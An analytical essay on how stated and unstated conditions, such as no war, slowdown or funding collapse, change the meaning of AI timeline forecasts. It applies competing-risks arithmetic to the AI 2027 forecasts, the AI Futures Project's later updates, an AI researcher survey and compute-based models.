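# Conditional and unconditional claims in forecasts of AI progress and risk

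## What it means for a forecast to be conditional

Forecasts about artificial intelligence mostly concern when AI systems will reach some level of ability and how likely they are to do great harm. The level people ask about most is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans do, though definitions vary. Companies, researchers, survey panels and forecasting websites all publish such forecasts, usually as a probability by a certain year or as a median, the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. Many of these forecasts are conditional, meaning they hold only if something else does, such as investors continuing to fund AI or no war cutting off the supply of chips. A reader who mistakes a conditional forecast for an unconditional one will misjudge what the forecaster expects, sometimes by a few percentage points and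 sometimes by decades.

The forecast "there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2030" can be read in two ways. It may be an unconditional claim about the actual world, allowing for any wars, bans or market crashes that might interrupt development. Or it may be a conditional claim that leaves "if nothing interrupts development" unstated. Two people who agree on every technical question can still disagree about which version to accept, because someone who thinks an interruption is quite likely could accept the conditional claim and reject the unconditional one. Readers cannot tell from the number alone which claim the forecaster meant.

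### The terms

A conditional forecast is a probability or date that applies only if a stated event occurs or a stated condition holds. An unconditional forecast averages over all possible futures, weighting each by how likely the forecaster thinks it is, so it still depends on the forecaster's assumptions.

Epidemiologists have to be careful about the same distinction, because people can die of something else before they develop the disease being studied. Kalager, Adami and colleagues (2021), in *Cancer outcomes research*, describe two answers to the question of how many women will receive a breast cancer diagnosis before the age of 75. The "real-world" answer allows for the women who will die of something else first. The "hypothetical" answer assumes that nobody dies of anything else before 75. Kalager and colleagues recommend the real-world figure for planning health services, which have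 to treat actual patients, and the hypothetical one for comparing populations whose other causes of death differ. By the same reasoning, the unconditional forecast is more useful to a government deciding how much to spend on preparing for AGI by 2030, and the conditional one is more useful to researchers debating how fast the technology can move.

An all-things-considered forecast is a forecaster's final view after adjusting a model's output for what the model leaves out. The name makes such a forecast sound more complete than it is, because people adjust for different things. In the discussion around *Broad Timelines*, an essay on how widely to spread one's probabilities over AI dates, one contributor says that the probabilities just stated might differ slightly from a full view that also defers to other people. Even a forecast that corrects for both the model's gaps and colleagues' opinions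 may still be conditional, for example on there being no war over Taiwan.

A baseline is a projection that assumes current policy or trends will continue. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) regularly publishes one for the federal budget. *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (Swagel, 2026), which presented the latest baseline to a Senate subcommittee, projects the budget and the economy over the next ten years if tax and spending laws generally stay as they are. CBO describes such projections as "not intended to predict budgetary or economic outcomes" and offers them as a neutral benchmark. Because Congress often changes tax law, a good baseline can be a poor prediction.

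A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, usually without a probability. The *Glossary* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, states that a scenario is neither a prediction nor a forecast. It also distinguishes projections from predictions, because a projection depends on assumptions, for instance about technology or the economy, that may turn out false. An older set of IPCC definitions, *Definitions and Role of Scenarios*, states that a projection becomes a forecast when someone calls it "most likely".

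A forecast's conditions can be stated or unstated. For example, Swagel states that the economic forecast behind the budget baseline reflects trade policy as of November 20, 2025, so readers who know that tariffs have changed since then also know which part of the forecast to distrust. An unstated condition is one that the forecaster relies on without writing it down, often without noticing it. Someone who extends a curve of past progress into the future, for example, assumes that the peace and funding of those past years will continue. Readers cannot correct for a condition they do not know about. If a recession comes and the forecast date for AGI passes without AGI, nobody can tell whether the forecaster misjudged the technology or was assuming there would be no recession. The forecaster could have prevented this ambiguity by adding a clause that stated the condition.

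### From branches to a single number

The link between conditional and unconditional forecasts is the law of total probability, an elementary theorem. Divide the future into cases that do not overlap and that between them cover everything. The probability of an outcome is then the sum, over all the cases, of the probability of the case times the probability of the outcome within it. Take a single possible disruption, meaning an event outside the forecasting model, such as a war, a funding collapse or a legal halt, that slows or stops AI development. There are two cases:

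P(milestone) = P(no disruption) × P(milestone | no disruption) + P(disruption) × P(milestone | disruption)

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 if nothing disrupts development before then. This is written P(AGI | no disruption) = 0.5, where the vertical bar means "given". If something does disrupt development, the forecaster still gives AGI a 20% chance, because the disruption might come late or do little damage. With a 70% chance of no disruption, the unconditional probability of AGI by 2030 is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.41. The forecaster can therefore say both "50% if nothing disrupts development" and "41%" without contradiction.

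The nine-point gap between the two forecasts equals the chance of disruption times the difference that disruption makes: 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.09. So a condition matters only when it has a fair chance of failing and its failure would change the outcome a good deal. A forecaster can safely leave out an asteroid strike, which is far too unlikely, and the resignation of one company's chief executive, which is likely enough but wouldn't stop the other companies. A war that cut off most of the world's advanced chips would plainly change the outcome, but people dispute how likely it is.

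The unconditional probability also depends on how likely AGI is if a disruption occurs, so readers can't calculate it when forecasters publish only the probability without disruption. If there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 without disruption and a 30% chance of disruption, the unconditional probability could be as low as 35%, if disruption rules out AGI by 2030, or as high as 50%, if disruption makes no difference. It could be even higher if the disruption is a war that sets off a crash programme to build AGI.

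### Two hazards in competition

Two branches are enough for one probability at one date. A timeline needs a probability at every date, and the chance that a disruption has occurred grows over time. The natural tool is the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Let h be the hazard rate of the milestone and d the hazard rate of a disruption that stops progress for good. The outcome depends on which event happens first, so statisticians call this a problem of competing risks.

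Allignol, Schumacher and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding competing risks*, recommend thinking of it as a simulation in two steps. First draw the time at which something happens, using the sum of the hazards, h + d. Then draw what it was: the milestone with probability h/(h+d), the disruption with probability d/(h+d). If both hazards are constant, the chance that something has happened by time T is 1 − e^(−(h+d)T). Multiplying by the milestone's share gives

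P(milestone by T) = h/(h+d) × (1 − e^(−(h+d)T))

*Target Trial Emulation Using Hospital-Based Observational Data*, a study of COVID-19 patients, uses the same formula for a patient's chance of dying in hospital, with going home alive as the competing event.

When d is zero, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−hT), which is the forecast conditional on nothing stopping development. If the conditional median is 5 years, h is (ln 2)/5, or about 13.9% a year. If d is 5% a year, the chance of reaching the milestone within 5 years falls from 50% to 45%, and the chance within 10 years falls from 75% to 62%. The median rises from 5 years to about 6. With d this low, a reader who mistook the conditional forecast for an unconditional one would make an error too small to matter for most purposes.

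For a forecaster whose conditional median is 20 years, h is about 3.5% a year, and the same calculation lowers the 20-year probability from 50% to 33%. The unconditional forecast has no median, because the probability of ever reaching the milestone is only h/(h+d), which is 41% here. With a 5% annual hazard of a permanent stop, the unconditional forecast has no median whenever the conditional median is longer than about 14 years, the value at which h equals d.

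A forecast of AI progress that leaves out war is implicitly conditional on no war disrupting that progress. This condition matters little if the forecast is for AGI in three years, because there is little time for a war to disrupt it. For a forecast of AGI around 2050, however, the possibility of war is about as important as the technology itself.

Assuming constant hazards simplifies the calculation but may understate the effect of disruption, because it allows the milestone to arrive in the first months, before much can go wrong. Suppose instead that the milestone cannot come early, and that all of the 50% sits just before the median date. Disruption could then occur at any point during the wait. The 5-year forecaster's probability becomes 0.5 × e^(−0.25), or 39%, compared with 45% under constant hazards. The 20-year forecaster's becomes 0.5 × e^(−1), or 18%, compared with 33%. Most people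 who expect AGI in twenty years do not think it is just as likely to come next spring, so the lower figure is probably more accurate for long timelines.

Since the result depends on both hazards, nobody can infer either one from a single published probability. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary cancer therapy that has no effect on the cancer but raises the risk of death from heart disease. Fewer patients die of cancer because more die of heart disease first, and a careless analyst would conclude that the therapy works against cancer. AI forecasts can be misread in the same way. A forecaster with a conditional median of 5 years and a 5% annual hazard of a permanent stop gives the technology a 45% chance of arriving by year five. So does a forecaster who expects no disruption but slightly slower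 progress, with a median of 5.8 years. By year twenty, the first forecaster's probability is 72% and the second's is 91%.

Averages are more likely to mislead than medians. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short online note, points out that any chance that AGI never arrives, because of a catastrophe or an indefinite ban, makes the expected arrival date infinite or undefined. Some people might therefore average over only the futures in which AGI does arrive. With competing hazards, the average wait in those futures is 1/(h+d), where h is the hazard of AGI arriving and d is the hazard of disruption, so a higher hazard of disruption produces a shorter wait. For the 20-year forecaster, it drops from about 29 years without disruption to about 12 years with it. AGI development is no faster, but the permanent stop has removed the futures in which AGI would have come late. A median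 over all futures, which the note finds to be the common choice among forecasters who define their terms, avoids this problem but sometimes doesn't exist.

### Interruptions that end

A permanent stop is the most extreme disruption to AI progress. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers whether rival states might deter each other from building advanced AI. It concludes that deterrence might slow progress, but finds a permanent halt implausible. Many other disruptions are temporary too. Investors come back after a crash, and governments can lift a moratorium.

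In an example with finite delays, interruptions arrive at a rate of 5% per year of active development, and each one freezes all progress for three years, after which work resumes where it left off. Each year of work then brings, on average, 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 years of waiting, so timelines stretch by roughly 15%. A 5-year median becomes about 5.7 years, and a 20-year median becomes about 23. The 20-year forecast still has a median this time. The size of the effect depends heavily on how long each freeze lasts, as a comparison with ten-year freezes shows.

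| Disruption, at 5% per year of development | Conditional median 5 years: chance by year 5 | New median | Conditional median 20 years: chance by year 20 | New median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5 years | 50% | 20 years |
| Three-year freeze | 46% | 5.7 years | 45% | 23 years |
| Ten-year freeze | 45% | 6 years | 38% | 29 years |
| Permanent stop | 45% | 6 years | 33% | none |

A ten-year freeze and a permanent stop give the same result for the short timeline, because a project frozen for ten years will not restart in time to affect a date six years away. A forecaster with a short timeline therefore does not need to ask whether the freeze would end.

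Real delays are seldom complete freezes. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had disclosed a delay in training in late November 2026. Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it in their own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this rule in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has committed to delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. In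 the formula, h falls during the wait but stays well above zero.

Some people want far longer interruptions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. A forecaster who writes "barring a deliberate slowdown" could mean to exclude Lifland's proposal or Anthropic's two-week interruption. The condition needs to specify the slowdown's length, because two weeks would hardly change any forecast measured in years, while many years would change nearly all of them.

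### When progress provokes disruption

The calculations above assume that h and d are independent, so the hazard of disruption stays at 5% a year however fast or slowly the technology advances. There are good reasons to doubt this assumption.

Leicht, in *Homeostatic AI Progress*, argues that very fast progress creates frictions that slow it down. Companies that grow very quickly become large product organisations, which innovate less. Impressive models attract customers, and because earlier decisions have already fixed the number of chips, serving those customers leaves fewer for developing the next model. The public also reacts more strongly to sudden change. Leicht contrasts the automation of weaving, which came quickly and led to violent uprisings, with that of agriculture, which was slow enough for workers and institutions to adapt. The first two mechanisms lower h, while public backlash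 raises d because it gives politicians a reason to crack down.

Leicht doubts that AI will speed up AI research enough to escape these frictions. That doubt has held up less well than the rest of the argument. Amodei proposed the waiting period as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", as quoted by Gould and Bostock. But the proposal also supports Leicht's main point, because a company's chief executive was calling for restraint in response to the speed of progress.

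Conflict may also depend on progress. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that states will act to disable a rival's AI project if it threatens to give the rival a decisive advantage. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If they are right, the risk of sabotage or attack rises as a project nears success. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war, and Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. *Against racing to AGI* is more hopeful about deterrence, arguing that it would prevent the race by slowing both sides. All three papers argue from incentives and have no past cases to draw on. They agree that disruption depends on progress but disagree on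 how violent the outcome would be.

Funding probably works the other way round. Leicht notes that investors will keep committing ever larger sums only if they see AI succeed in actual use. Disappointing progress would therefore bring on a funding collapse, so this part of d rises when h falls.

Dependence of the first sort can undo the lesson about short timelines, because speed protects a forecast from disruption only to the extent that opposition does not speed up too. The earlier forecaster, with a conditional median of 20 years and a 5% annual hazard of a permanent stop, reaches 33% by year 20 and can never exceed 41%. If the technology moves four times as fast, the conditional median falls to 5 years, and with the hazard still at 5% the chance by year 5 is 45%. But if the hazard also rises fourfold, to 20% a year, everything in the formula happens four times sooner, so the chance by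 year 5 is 33% and the ceiling is still 41%. A fourfold response may well be too strong, but any increase in the hazard removes some of the protection.

One cause can also change both hazards. Suppose a treaty slows development, cutting h by a fifth, and eases the rivalry between states, cutting d by half. For the forecaster with the 5-year median and the 5% hazard, the chance of reaching the milestone by year five falls from 45% to 40%, but the chance of ever reaching it rises from 73% to 82%. Allignol and colleagues describe a similar effect in medicine, where a treatment can lower the hazard of a disease and yet more patients eventually get it, if the treatment lowers the competing hazard by a larger proportion.

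Forecasters cannot learn from data how strong the dependence is between the date on which AGI would have arrived and the date on which disruption would have struck. Allignol and colleagues point out that the dependence between such hidden times is in general impossible to identify, since the times themselves are unobservable. If a war ends AI development in 2029, nobody will ever learn when AGI would otherwise have come. Medical statisticians who want the hypothetical-world figure have to make up for this with further information. *Estimating causal effects in the presence of competing events using regression standardisation* requires them to account for the common causes of both events, and they have many patients to work with. AI forecasters have only one history, so they have to supply the dependence by judgement. In doing so, they have to remember that the absence of a crackdown may itself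 be a sign of slow progress, so the probability of AGI given no crackdown need not equal the probability if someone prevented one.

For the same reason, it is risky to combine one expert's technical timeline with another's yearly rate of wars and bans in the formula. The rate should be for a world where AI advances as fast as the first expert expects, but the second expert may have been thinking of a world where AI advances much more slowly.

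## What published AI timelines assume

Well-known AI timelines have conditions stated in chart captions, in the wording of survey questions, and in an appendix written more than a year after the forecast came out. Some also have conditions that the forecasters had not settled among themselves. *AI 2027* is the best place to start because its forecasters have published models, personal adjustments to those models and several updates, and have openly changed their account of what their dates mean.

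### The caption on the AI 2027 forecast

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe one path to superhuman AI in detail, with one ending in which the race continues and another in which the developers slow down. The year in the title was the one they thought most likely, but they explained in a note added in November 2025 that their medians were somewhat later, as happens when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said on episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing.

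The probabilities are in a companion document, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which forecasts when the leading company will have a "superhuman coder". It defines this as AI that does the coding work of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and is efficient enough that the company could run 30 copies for every human engineer on 5% of its computing capacity.

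Lifland and Jurkovic built two models. The first extends a trend in the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had put the horizon at 15 minutes for an 80% success rate in early 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that it was doubling about every four and a half months. The second model, called benchmarks-and-gaps, first forecasts when AI will match the best humans on a set of AI research tasks lasting up to eight hours. It then adds the months needed to close each gap between those tasks and the real job, such as working in very large codebases or without automatic feedback.

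The conditions are in the caption of the lead chart. The forecasters assume no "large-scale catastrophes", such as a solar flare, a pandemic or nuclear war, "no government or self-imposed slowdown" and "no significant supply chain disruptions". A few lines further down, however, they describe an all-things-considered forecast that accounts for both models and for "other possible influences such as geopolitics and macroeconomics". Excluding nuclear war, a government slowdown and broken supply chains seems to leave little room for geopolitics, though they may have meant milder influences, such as subsidies or tight credit.

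The conditions certainly cover the benchmarks-and-gaps model. Lifland and Jurkovic repeat two of them in the section on that model, omitting the one about supply chains. It is less clear whether the conditions also cover the all-things-considered figures. The caption later refers to "all forecasts", which suggests that they do, but the summary's mention of geopolitics suggests that they don't. The table gives both sets of medians and the range to which each forecaster assigned 80% probability. The figures from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, combine the views of three professional forecasters.

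| Forecaster | Benchmarks-and-gaps model | All-things-considered |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Jurkovic | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
| FutureSearch | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Every median in the right-hand column is a year or two later. At least for Lifland, there is good evidence that this delay mostly reflected doubts about the model rather than an allowance for wars, crashes and bans. Looking back in December 2025, Lifland attributed the move to 2030 to "unknown unknowns" in the model. In May 2025 Lifland had corrected several weaknesses in the benchmarks-and-gaps model, chiefly its treatment of diminishing returns to research, and the model's median moved from December 2028 to March 2030. These corrections alone produced roughly the delay that Lifland had added by judgement a month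 earlier, so the delay can be explained without any allowance for disruption.

Jurkovic's range also suggests that the forecast makes no allowance for disruption. Adding a chance of disruption should push the late end of a forecast later, but Jurkovic's moved earlier, from 2044 to 2040. This is weaker evidence, because Jurkovic also drew on the time-horizon model, whose range ended in 2033, and its earlier dates could hide a small allowance for disruption. Still, a cautious reader should treat every date in the table as subject to the condition in the caption.

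### A condition that became part of the model

In Lifland and Jurkovic's benchmarks-and-gaps model, compute grows half as fast from 2029, because they thought companies would struggle to keep raising their spending if a superhuman coder had not arrived by then. Growth in the number of human researchers slows in a similar way from about 2028. The forecast therefore allows for slower growth in investment, but not for a collapse in which companies cancel their data centres.

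When an assumption is a quantity in the model, readers can change it and see how the forecast date moves. If it is only stated in a caption and turns out to be false, they are left with no forecast. Lifland's May 2025 revision gives some idea of how much such changes can matter. A new schedule for labour growth moved the benchmarks-and-gaps median by four months, and a new schedule for compute growth moved it by two. Neither moved the time-horizon median. The correction for diminishing returns moved the benchmarks-and-gaps median by eight months and the time-horizon median by thirteen.

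Those effects are small partly because the forecast dates are early. If half the probability falls before 2029, a slowdown that begins in 2029 cannot change that half. By December 2025 the group's model gave later dates, and input growth mattered more. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the superhuman coder in December 2031 on Lifland's median settings, compared with January 2027 in the faster version of the old time-horizon model. The forecasters attributed about one year of that five-year difference to slower growth in compute and in the number of researchers, and about two years to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

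Government action is harder to quantify, and neither model includes it. The designers of a war game based on AI 2027 thought leaving it out did little harm at first, because they considered major government intervention unlikely before anyone had built an automated research engineer. They expected that governments would then "consider extreme moves". In their exercises Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games end in a world war. If they are right, assuming no government slowdown is fairly safe for forecasts of the superhuman coder but much less safe for anything later.

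Forecasts of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating coding to far exceeding human ability, can depend on whether governments intervene. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow full automation of coding within three years, up from the model's 43%. Lifland raised the estimate mainly because he expected AI to automate chip production and the wider economy too, and because researchers could switch to work needing less compute. He added that unknown limitations would tend to slow progress. But the war game's designers expect governments to step in during those three years, so the 60% is best read as applying only if they don't.

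### What "all things considered" covered

The December 2025 model centres on a milestone called the automated coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. With Lifland's settings, the model's median date for this milestone was late 2030. Lifland's all-things-considered median was mid-2032, and the date by which Lifland was 90% confident it would be reached moved from 2062 to 2085.

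Lifland's two main reasons were mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data, both of which concern the technology or the forecaster's understanding of it. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but spread the probability more widely, with a 9% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that it would still not exist in 2050. His reasons included doubts about METR's trend, the recent pace of progress, private information and a general wish to be cautious, but not wars, bans or recessions.

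A gap between a model's output and a forecaster's final view doesn't necessarily mean that the forecaster has allowed for disruptions such as catastrophe or regulation. Neither does a long tail, such as a 90th percentile of 2085. Lifland later published a forecast that explicitly left out slowdowns, and its 90th percentile was still October 2070.

The next revision was also purely technical. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo (2026) explained that they had added newer AI systems to the data and now thought the time horizon was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo had also lowered the time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one.

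In an appendix to its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project admitted that it had not been very clear about whether it was forecasting when AI would actually reach milestones or when AI would reach them if nobody slowed development down. Its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but in practice the forecasters "hadn't thought much about this", and some had explicitly assumed that there would be no slowdown. The project edited those materials and announced that its future forecasts would be conditional on things going "as fast as is technically feasible".

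That admission is better evidence of what the earlier figures meant than the wording of a caption. If the forecasters were making different assumptions, Lifland's and Kokotajlo's medians may have differed partly because they were forecasting different things. This was probably a small part of the gap, since their disagreements over the technology were large, but nobody can work out how small from the published numbers.

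### "As fast as is technically feasible"

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, state the new condition in the sentence that introduces their dates, which is clearly better than putting it in a caption or supplement. Their forecasts for the automated coder follow.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
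| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The condition is less precise than the one from April 2025. Taken literally, it would require far more than the absence of a slowdown, because no company develops AI as fast as is technically feasible. Companies use many of their chips to serve customers, and investors limit how much money they can raise. The group's own model includes limits on investment, so the forecasters can't have meant the phrase literally. The only example they give is the absence of government intervention. They presumably mean that nobody deliberately slows AI development, but it's unclear whether a recession or a war would violate the condition.

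The change also makes it harder to compare one update with the next. Between April and August, Kokotajlo's median moved from mid-2028 to November 2027 and Lifland's from mid-2030 to January 2030. The forecasters call these shifts small and give technical reasons for them. But if either forecaster had previously allowed for slowdowns, dropping that allowance would make the median earlier even without new information about AI. A plot of these medians as a single series should mark August 2026 as a possible change in what they measure.

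Three months later the dates moved much further. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

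Their headline forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". This wording is better than August's because it is about what people choose to do. It also allows for small delays such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, but readers must still decide how long a delay must be to count as substantial.

The November update contains a second kind of condition that is easy to confuse with the first. Lifland and colleagues ran their existing model many times and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, the figure they had derived from METR's report. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the median moved later, because AI's contribution must then have been growing more slowly than in a typical run.

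Relying on METR's estimate is also conditioning in the statistical sense, but the condition is a claim about the present. If the estimate is wrong, the February date is wrong, and better measurement could show that fairly soon. The assumption of no slowdown is about the future, so no measurement of today's models can test it. The forecasters had good reason to be careful about the evidence, because before METR's report even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of theirs, had put less than 4% on a speed-up of that size by November.

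The same post calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, so its authors are trying to make their own condition false. They would presumably be delighted if 2027 passed without a superhuman AI researcher because governments had listened. In that case, stating the condition would protect them from the charge that they were simply wrong. But it could also protect them when they were wrong, if a modest slowdown happened and people disagreed about whether it was substantial. The best way to prevent this is to say in advance how long a delay would have to be before the forecast no longer applies.

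Readers comparing this forecast with one that disagrees have to check the conditions on both. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and presents this as a disagreement with the AI Futures Project. Mowshowitz attaches no condition to that figure, but says elsewhere in the post that collective action to limit progress would lengthen the timelines. Suppose someone gives a 55% chance if nobody slows development, and a 15% chance of a slowdown strict enough to rule out the milestone in 2027. Their unconditional probability is 0.85 × 0.55, or about 47%, so they would agree with both sides.

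Mowshowitz then switches to a conditional claim, writing that it would be surprising to see nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 "if we do nothing to slow down". A reader could easily mistake the two claims for parts of the same forecast.

### Surveys and brain-based models

In surveys, the condition can be part of the question. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It told them to assume that human scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption. The combined forecast had a median of 2047, and that date depends on the assumption for everyone who answered as instructed.

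Respondents may have differed on which events the instruction excluded as disruptions to science. A nuclear war would certainly disrupt science, but a treaty that banned only the largest AI training runs would leave biology, physics and most of computer science untouched. One respondent could reasonably have counted such a treaty as part of the future they were forecasting, while another might have left it out. The published median combines both kinds of answer, so it doesn't show what the researchers thought about regulation.

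The survey's clause matters far more than the condition in Kokotajlo's forecast because the survey's median is much further away. Kokotajlo's median of November 2027 was about 15 months away when it appeared, while the survey's was 24 years away. The same illustrative 5% chance per year of a permanent stop lowers the probability of reaching the milestone by the median date from 50% to 49% for Kokotajlo's forecast and to 31% for the survey, if the hazards of the milestone and the stop are both constant. If the milestone can't arrive early and all of the 50% is concentrated just before the median date, the figures are 47% and 15%.

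The survey's sensitivity to wording is a still larger problem than disruption. As the AI Futures Project points out, the median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. The two descriptions are close enough that one would expect similar answers. The results also depended heavily on whether researchers were given a year and asked for a probability, or given a probability and asked for a year. Treating the survey's median as an unconditional forecast would be false precision when a change of wording can move it by almost 70 years. The answers are also from 2023, and much has happened since.

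In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain, allowed for improvements in algorithms, and calculated when that much computation would be available. Her median date for AI with at least as big an impact as the Industrial Revolution was 2050. In 2022, she revised it to about 2040.

A calculation of this kind gives the date when developers will have enough compute, but doesn't consider whether a government will let them use it. That is a serious omission in a forecast made thirty years ahead, because regulation may be the largest factor of all. A wrong guess about chip prices might move the date by five years, while an effective ban could move it by fifty. A reader who used Cotra's 2050 estimate for planning would have needed a separate view on politics, and the report's detail about neurons and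 chips could easily have distracted them from forming one.

So far, though, the big errors have come from misjudging technical progress. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which estimates the required compute in the same way, gave 2040 when Davidson built it. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than expected, and with updated data the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. Since 2001, Shane Legg has given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and that forecast looks good today despite a financial crisis and a pandemic. This is only one run of history, and by section 1's arithmetic many forecasts should survive two decades even if the hazard is fairly high. But it does suggest that "no pandemic", one of the conditions in the April 2025 caption, is the wrong condition, because a pandemic can happen without invalidating the forecast. A disruption large enough to slow AI research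 would invalidate it, whatever the cause.

### Trends and partial forecasts

METR's simplest forecast extends its own trend, assuming that time horizons grow exponentially with calendar time. The AI Futures Project objects that this ignores changes in the growth of compute and labour, as well as AI speeding up its own development. Companies raised their spending enormously during the years from which METR drew the trend, so extending it means assuming that the inputs keep growing at the same rate. The omitted factors have opposite effects on the pace of progress, which may be why the straight line has been hard to beat, but a funding collapse would remove only the factor that speeds progress up.

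The AI Futures Project suggests, as a rule of thumb, expecting a trend to last about as long as it has lasted already. On that rule, a trend that began in 2019 is good evidence for the next several years but poor evidence for 2050. The project does run its model past 2050, but warns that the longer the extrapolation, the more likely reality is to depart from the model.

Some forecasts cover only what happens after an earlier milestone. Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, a guide to the research institute's forecasting work, lists a July 2026 report titled "Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity". The report is about what could limit progress once AI does the research. A reader who wants a calendar date has to add a forecast of when AI will do the research, and the date then depends on all of that forecast's conditions too. Davidson's similar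 calculation, which the November update uses, has superintelligence arriving in about a year if AI can keep accelerating through better software alone. That condition is a disputed technical claim, and it may be less likely to hold than the condition that governments don't slow AI down.

Prediction markets and forecasting websites come closest to giving an unconditional figure. The AI Futures Project cites a combination of forecasts from two such sites, Metaculus and Manifold, which in December 2025 gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. Unless the rules make an exception, a question about whether something will happen by 2030 resolves to no if it hasn't happened by then, whether the cause was a hard technical problem or a war. Forecasters who want to be right therefore have to allow for both. The forecasts still aren't fully unconditional, because forecasters gain nothing from allowing for a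 catastrophe that leaves nobody to settle the question.

### Whether forecasters may leave shocks out

The AI Futures Project says it chose a conditional forecast because this is more informative than trying to account for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown. The choice has merit, since Lifland and Kokotajlo have spent years studying how fast AI improves but have no comparable advantage in predicting what Congress or the Chinese government will do. If they combined their technical and political forecasts into one number, readers with better political judgement could not separate the two.

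Governments also have reason to want the conditional version, because a forecast that assumes regulation can lead them to put it off. Suppose a forecaster thinks the technology could arrive in 2028 but publishes 2033 because they expect regulators to delay it. A minister reads this, concludes that there is plenty of time, and puts off the regulation that the 2033 date depended on. A forecast of what happens without regulation avoids this problem, as the CBO's baseline does for tax law.

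Anyone planning for the actual world needs an unconditional forecast. If every expert publishes only conditional forecasts, planners will probably treat them as unconditional. Their mistakes will mostly be to expect AI too early, because the events that forecasters leave out would usually delay it. It is hard to think of an omitted shock that would bring AI forward, apart from something like a wartime crash programme.

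Forecasters also have information about disruption that political experts lack, because they know how alarming they expect AI to become and when. If a crackdown is most likely just after AI automates its own research, a forecast of that milestone helps predict when the crackdown would happen. Forecasters could keep this separate from their main forecast by giving a rough second number, such as the probability they assign to the condition holding until the median date, and readers could combine the two.

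On balance, a forecast can legitimately leave out shocks if it states that condition next to the number, specifically enough for readers to tell when it has failed. "No slowdown of more than six months before the end of 2027, from any cause" would be specific enough. The April 2025 caption was specific about causes but didn't make clear which figures it covered. The August 2026 condition covers every figure but is vague about causes. None of the forecasts below meets both requirements.

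| Forecast | Stated conditions | Silent or unclear | Unconditional figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and Jurkovic, benchmarks-and-gaps model, April 2025 | No large catastrophe; no government or self-imposed slowdown; no significant supply-chain disruption (caption only) | No collapse in funding | No |
| Lifland and Jurkovic, all-things-considered, April 2025 | The caption's, if they apply | How much geopolitics and macroeconomics counted | Unclear |
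| AI Futures Project, adjusted medians, December 2025 | None next to the medians | Whether slowdowns count; the forecasters differed | Unclear |
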